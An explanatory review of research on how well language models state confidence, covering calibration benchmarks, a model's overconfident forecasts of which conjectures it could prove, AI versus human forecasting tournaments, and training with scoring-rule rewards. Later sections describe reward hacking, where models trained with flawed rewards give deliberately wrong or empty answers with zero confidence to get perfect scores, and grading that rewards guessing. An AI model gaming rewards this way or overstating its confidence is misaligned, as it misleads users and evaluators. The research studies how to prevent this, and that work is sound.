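One option in four is correct, so saying 25% every time would score 0.1875. Only one of the six results beats that.

The models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases. Who typed an answer is at most weak evidence about whether it is right, so this difference is mostly incoherence. A simple remedy may be to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be correct.

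### Questions with known answers

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 for an answer and a percentage on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so that no model could have met them in training. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over. Another quarter were calculations, and another asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

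Each model answered every question three times. When a model refused to answer, the researchers recorded a random answer for it with 25% confidence. Leaving those questions out would have favoured models that refuse the hard ones.

A model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103 to three decimal places. Gemini Pro answered the most questions correctly (82.7%), but the researchers rank Claude as the best calibrated. The test had 200 questions, too few to rank the two on such a small difference. The models with reasonable accuracy but poor Brier scores are much stronger evidence that a model can be accurate without estimating its confidence well.

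The Brier score also depends on accuracy and resolution, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini, but answered only 70.5% of questions correctly. If each had stated their overall accuracy on every question, Gemini (82.7% correct) would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore lowered Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. The volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

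On the "unknowable" questions, the better models usually gave 25% as their confidence but were right far more often than that. The usual colours of kiosks are evidence about the colour of a particular kiosk, even for someone who has never seen it. These models had apparently used such knowledge to choose an answer but not to set their confidence.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 had an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence depends only weakly on difficulty, so when a test gets harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does.

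Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it directly with the model's answer. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, while the correct figure was 10%. That gap alone implies an average Brier divergence of at least 0.06.

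Models that reason before answering did much better on this test. Their confidence averaged 53.5% across the four ranges, against a correct average of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. The reasoning models' overconfidence also rose less with difficulty. On a scale where 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty, they averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the study, scored 0.996.

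### Predicting which conjectures it can prove

A model that can estimate its own chance of success can help people decide which problems to give it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on research mathematics. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved spaces. It chose only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. Over the next three weeks it tried to settle them all, with access to the literature, computation and parallel copies of itself.

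The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, two had flawed wording that allowed a trivial answer, and three had no clear true-or-false statement. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and the researchers had the proofs checked in the proof language Lean. Nine new results in research mathematics is impressive, but it is far fewer than the roughly 54 implied by the model's forecasts.

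| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The average forecast was 0.617, but the success rate was only 0.103. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% every time would have scored. A constant forecast of 0.103 would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.09, although nobody could have known the success rate in advance.

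In Murphy's decomposition, calculated from the table, miscalibration adds about 0.267 to the penalty and base-rate uncertainty adds 0.093, while resolution subtracts only 0.010. (These combine to 0.350 because forecasts vary slightly within each band.) Replacing each forecast with its band's success rate would lower the score to about 0.083. That is only slightly better than the constant forecast, and the improvement is probably exaggerated because the same nine successes are used both to set the new forecasts and to score them.

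The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. In randomly chosen pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUROC, and random forecasts would score 50%. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Someone with limited computation would have done well to try the highest-rated problems first, though the model failed to solve most of them.

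According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often treated a plausible first step as a nearly complete proof. Its highest forecast, 90%, was for a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities but then couldn't prove.

### What happens when the model picks the problems

Selecting problems by the model's confidence makes the gap between its forecasts and its success rate larger than it would be on problems in general, because estimates that are high partly by mistake are more likely to pass the cut. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, but mistakenly rates 900 of them at 5% and 100 at 55%. Its average forecast is exactly 10%, so it isn't overconfident overall. But in a study that keeps only the problems rated at 50% or more, the average forecast will be 55% and the success rate about 10%.

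Selection can't create such a gap for a perfectly calibrated model, because calibration has to hold at every stated probability, including 55%. So the conjecture study shows that this model's forecasts above 50% were far too high in this field. It doesn't show whether forecasts below 50% were accurate, or whether the model overestimates itself on average. A good forecaster would also have allowed for the fact that the problems were unsolved, which is evidence that they are hard.

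The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons too. The model chose problems it expected to settle in one or two focused sessions, but the researchers then had it do something slightly different. Some problems were also closely related, so one argument solved two and another solved three. The researchers' 95% interval for the success rate treats the problems as independent, but its upper end is only 18.5%, so modest corrections would still leave most of the gap.

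Models also overrate themselves on tasks that someone else chose. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models computer tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing code, and asked for a probability of success before the model acted. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable parameters, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. One of the small models estimated an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts.

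GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on the first set, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. This advantage came with a high success rate of 72.8%. A constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored 0.198 or better, so GLM-5.2's own forecasts did no better than that.

### Estimates that change during a task

Raghu and colleagues' *Trajectory Proper Score* is a weighted score for an agent's step-by-step forecasts. By default, it gives early steps more weight because mistakes there can affect everything that follows. In a three-step task, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

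A common alternative is to average the agent's forecasts and score the average, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 50% at the first step and rises to 80% at the second. If it reports both honestly, the average is 65%, with an expected Brier score of 0.183. If it reports 100% at the second step instead, the average rises to 75% and the expected score improves to 0.163. Scoring each step separately removes this incentive.

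Raghu and colleagues tested the score on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in 201 runs of a customer-service benchmark. Most of the model's stated probabilities were near 90%, 95% or 100%. Its average log score was 5.66 worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. Recalibrating the probabilities with a smooth curve made the log score 0.008 better than the constant forecast's, but changed AUROC by only 0.01. Rankings alone would not have revealed the large error in the original probabilities. The corrected forecasts still carried almost no information, which an evaluator might not have noticed from the improvement in the log score alone.

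Some runs never produce an outcome to score. In a simulated online shop, 163 of Gemma's 500 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. The researchers excluded the other 192, which ended because the model wrote commands in the wrong format, since such errors are probably related to failure. On the finished runs alone, the recalibrated forecasts had an average log score of 0.816. Counting the 145 unfinished runs as failures improved the average to 0.657, although the model's forecasts and behaviour were the same.

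The improvement came from low forecasts on runs that the researchers had assumed would fail. If some of those runs would have succeeded with more time, the score rewards the model for being too pessimistic. Raghu and colleagues also give an exact version of the score, which weights success and failure by the probability that the unfinished run would have succeeded. Estimating that probability requires repeatedly restarting the run from where it stopped.

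### Forecasting future events

AI systems' forecasts of future events are usually compared with those of skilled people, such as *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

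ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions, because forecasters don't all answer the same ones. For example, a score of 0.12 on questions where others average 0.15 is better than a score of 0.10 on questions where others average 0.09. The benchmark's "dataset" questions use published series such as share prices, and its "market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events.

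The institute tested whether the superforecasters' lead over each system in the overall ranking could be due to chance. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those of xAI and Google DeepMind, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but also with a modest difference. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, which the institute says gets less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

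Metaculus avoids that problem by having professionals and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions in the same season. Its *head-to-head score* for a yes-or-no question is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}$$

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, so zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

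| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 is like the difference between forecasts of 70% and 70.2%. The two-sided p-value for the summer result is 0.935, so if the bots and professionals were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that they are equally good. The gap and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a professional lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6.

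Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison requires both sides to have the same evidence. In the spring season, Metaculus gave the professionals three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes. The professionals could discuss the questions with one another, and the bots could read slightly later news. Neither advantage is obviously large, but the average scores are so close that the gap could easily reflect these advantages as well as skill.

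Evidence can also include other people's forecasts. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that AI systems on ForecastBench may be repeating market prices. It cites an earlier finding by the institute that runs ForecastBench that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. A program that copies a good market's price gets a good score without doing any inference. Its forecasts are useful, but it can make them only where a market exists. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are much like dataset questions.

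Leaked answers are a greater danger when researchers test a model on past events. The model's training data may include the outcome, or its search tool may return an article written afterwards. Suppose a system's Brier score is 0.20 on questions whose answers haven't leaked. If the answers to a tenth of the questions have leaked, and the system predicts those correctly with certainty, its average falls to 0.18. That change is larger than many differences between leading systems. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem by using events that haven't happened yet, which is their main advantage.

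The questions must also be numerous and reasonably independent. If 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and the questions in each group always have the same answer, they provide little more information than 20 questions. Choosing the best bots by their results on the questions used for the comparison would favour the lucky ones. In the spring, Metaculus avoided this by choosing its bot team by results on questions that the professionals didn't answer.

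A good result on one kind of question may not carry over to others. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He asks how far this extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because, if the condition never comes true, there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

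### Why a tie doesn't mean the best possible forecast

As with the coin agents, equal average scores don't show how far either side is from the best possible forecast. Suppose both sides say 60% for every event in a set, and 60% of the events happen, but the evidence available to both showed that half of the events had a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance. Both sides are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.24, but a forecaster who used the evidence fully would expect a better score of 0.15.

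Disagreement between people and AI systems can reveal part of how far each falls short of the best forecast possible with their combined evidence. If they give an event probabilities a and b, the Brier score of the midpoint is the average of their two scores minus (a − b)²/4, whether or not the event happens. If people and AI systems have equal average scores but typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would beat both by 0.01. Each must therefore score at least 0.01 worse than the best possible forecast. If their forecasts are nearly identical, this test can't detect a shortfall, though they could still share the same mistakes.

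## Training AI systems with scoring rules

One likely reason AI systems overstate their confidence is that developers usually reward them only for being right. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a question many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.05, which is more than the model gets for saying "I don't know". A lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful proof, and the reward doesn't depend on how sure the model said it was.

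*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about tests. It proves that under right-or-wrong grading, declining to answer is never the best response, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks it reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such results, so the tests also encourage guessing.

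### Stating the penalty for an error

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalize errors and tell the model the size of the penalty. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. School exams have long used such penalties. Stating the penalty in the question lets the model adapt to the stakes, since an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented acronym.

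One test of the idea used SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model was also tested with a safeguard, in which it answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score, and Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated rules equivalent to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question and score zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

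In ordinary use, people rarely state a threshold. An answer also shows only that the model's confidence is above it, so a user can't tell 76% confidence from 99%.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict text, then *post-train* it to follow instructions and solve problems. Several papers from 2022 and 2023 found that pretrained models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions. The best-known example is a pair of OpenAI charts for GPT-4, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

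Pretraining encourages calibration because its penalty is the log score. Recalibrating a miscalibrated model would improve that score, and training tends to make such simple corrections. Rewards for correctness or for pleasing users don't encourage calibration in this way.

Post-training has also worsened calibration in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models, using the probabilities each model assigned to the answer tokens. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 and the Brier score by 0.065. Putting the question in a chat format added another 0.027 to ECE. ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 0.062 to 0.384 for the smallest Gemma 3, so post-training doesn't always cause severe miscalibration.

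Calibrated token probabilities don't help a reader who sees only the text, so the model has to state its uncertainty to warn them. A pretrained model might correctly spread its probability over 365 possible birthdays, then print one as fact. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

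### Rewarding correctness and honesty together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write an answer followed by its confidence q. They call the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

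Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose the weather, a model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts. It could therefore get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that this strategy does not maximize the expected reward, which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right.

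The proof is short. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as in the earlier proof that the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is therefore

$$p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the best report is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the most likely one.

A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports 100%. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it scores 0.

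### Why the log score fails in its place

If the reward subtracts the log score instead, an honest model's expected reward is p minus the entropy of p. At a 60% chance of being right, that is 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of 0. This is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

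An honest model's expected reward is its expected reward for correctness minus the floor, which is the expected penalty for an honest report. This total always rises with p, the probability of being right, only if the floor never rises faster than the expected reward for correctness. If a right answer earns one point, the Brier score meets this condition, because its floor, p(1 − p), has a slope of 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score does not, because its floor is the entropy curve, which is infinitely steep at p = 0. When p is small enough, the model's expected reward therefore falls as p rises. A larger reward for correctness shrinks the range of p where this happens but never eliminates it. Even if a right answer earned 5 points, a model with a 0.1% chance of being right would do better to give an answer that was certainly wrong.

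Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a toy task, in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model trained with the log version almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its accuracy was 0%. The model trained with the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On a realistic set of questions, however, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy, close to the Brier version's 62.1%, which shows that training may not produce the deliberate errors that a reward favours.

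This problem arises because the model chooses which answer it is scored on. When there is a fixed list of possible answers, developers can avoid it by having the model give a probability to each one. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to tasks such as routing legal documents and uses a proper scoring rule directly as the training penalty.

### What the training changed

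The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack information it needed. They then tested the model on other HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
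|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness scored the same as a model that always reports 100% confidence, which at 63.0% accuracy gives an expected calibration error (ECE) and a Brier score of 0.37 each. The trained model's ECE was lower than the pretrained model's because it was right more often.

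RLCR lowered the Brier score by 0.16, and most of this gain came from better calibration. A model with the same accuracy that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would score about 0.235, so varying confidence between questions improves the score by only about 0.025. The separate confidence model did almost as well on these questions, but it requires training and running a second large model.

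RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward improves calibration more than the analysis does. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

### Which rewards can be gamed

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general condition for a reward that never favours deliberate errors. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). For smooth rewards, the condition is that there is a weight w(q), never negative, such that

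$$f'(q)=(1-q)\,w(q),\qquad g'(q)=-q\,w(q),\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

The two equations make the reward proper. As the stated confidence q rises, the reward increases at rate (1 − q)w(q) if the answer is right and decreases at rate q·w(q) if it is wrong. The expected gain equals the expected loss exactly when q is the true probability that the answer is right.

The inequality removes the incentive to be wrong. Under the two equations, an honest model's expected reward has slope f(p) − g(p), so it never falls as p rises if a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises with confidence, we only need to check this at zero confidence. RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 there. The Brier score alone fails because a right answer earns −1 there and a wrong one earns 0.

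Tan and colleagues also relate this to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Suppose a model is asked the same question under every threshold t, and a stated confidence of q counts as choosing to answer whenever t is below q. Any weighted average of the resulting scores satisfies the condition. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

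They then trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with rewards that meet the condition and rewards that don't. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
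| Correctness minus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty doubled, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does best to give up on questions it will probably get wrong. Accuracy fell most on hard questions, by more than half, and least on easy ones, by about a sixth, which matches this prediction. By the end of training, a model with this kind of reward might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

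When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy was almost zero on all four datasets tested. Damani and colleagues found the same when they started from a model that had already learned to answer well. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in 0% accuracy but a perfect Brier score and ECE. Comparisons of systems that choose their own answers therefore need to include accuracy alongside these scores.

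A flawed reward can also look harmless on some problems. Doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Meeting the condition makes honest effort the best policy, but training may not find that policy. One reward that meets the condition, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, cut accuracy on easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

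### Leaning towards caution or boldness

Many rewards meet the condition, and they differ in how they treat small errors in each direction. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. This table gives the expected reward a model loses by stating 80% or 40% instead:

| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
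| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

All three are strictly proper, so the choice between them matters only for a model that can't work out its exact chance of being right. In tests on three small models, rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily generally made the models less overconfident. The exception was one model on one set of math problems, where many answers were in an invalid format. Developers therefore have some control over whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence, which is useful if overconfidence would do more harm.

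### Whether the calibration carries over

Damani and colleagues also tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Accuracy was 53.9% after training for correctness and 56.2% after RLCR. Training for correctness made calibration on these questions slightly worse, raising average ECE from the pretrained model's 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR made it much better, lowering ECE to 0.21. The separate confidence model, which was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, had an ECE of 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.27 on the new questions, compared with RLCR's 0.21 for both.

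RLCR gave similar improvements when the researchers trained on mathematics or started from other models. On unfamiliar questions, ECE was 0.20 rather than 0.48 for OLMo 2, and 0.17 rather than 0.29 for Qwen3.

Despite the improvement, the ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still seven times the figure on HotpotQA. Recalibrating the model on each new set of questions could therefore lower the average Brier score by at least 0.04. The model was also less coherent on unfamiliar questions. Its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question added up to more than 1, compared with about 1 on HotpotQA.

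Good calibration on one new task can be a coincidence. On a set of common-sense questions, all the models answered about 90% correctly, so the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated even though it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset.

Later papers identify limits in the training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model already produces, so it cannot reward a stated confidence of 30% if the model never gives one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, stated confidences clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after RLCR. It proposes reading the confidence from the model as a continuous number, which training can adjust directly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*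 (2026) instead trains the answer and the confidence separately, and reports better calibration with similar or higher accuracy for several models.

These experiments use questions with a single checkable answer. Tan and colleagues note that it is unclear how a model should respond when it lacks the information to answer. It could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or make its best guess with a confidence near zero. If the grader accepts only the factual answer, the first response gets the worst possible Brier score and the second gets nearly the best.
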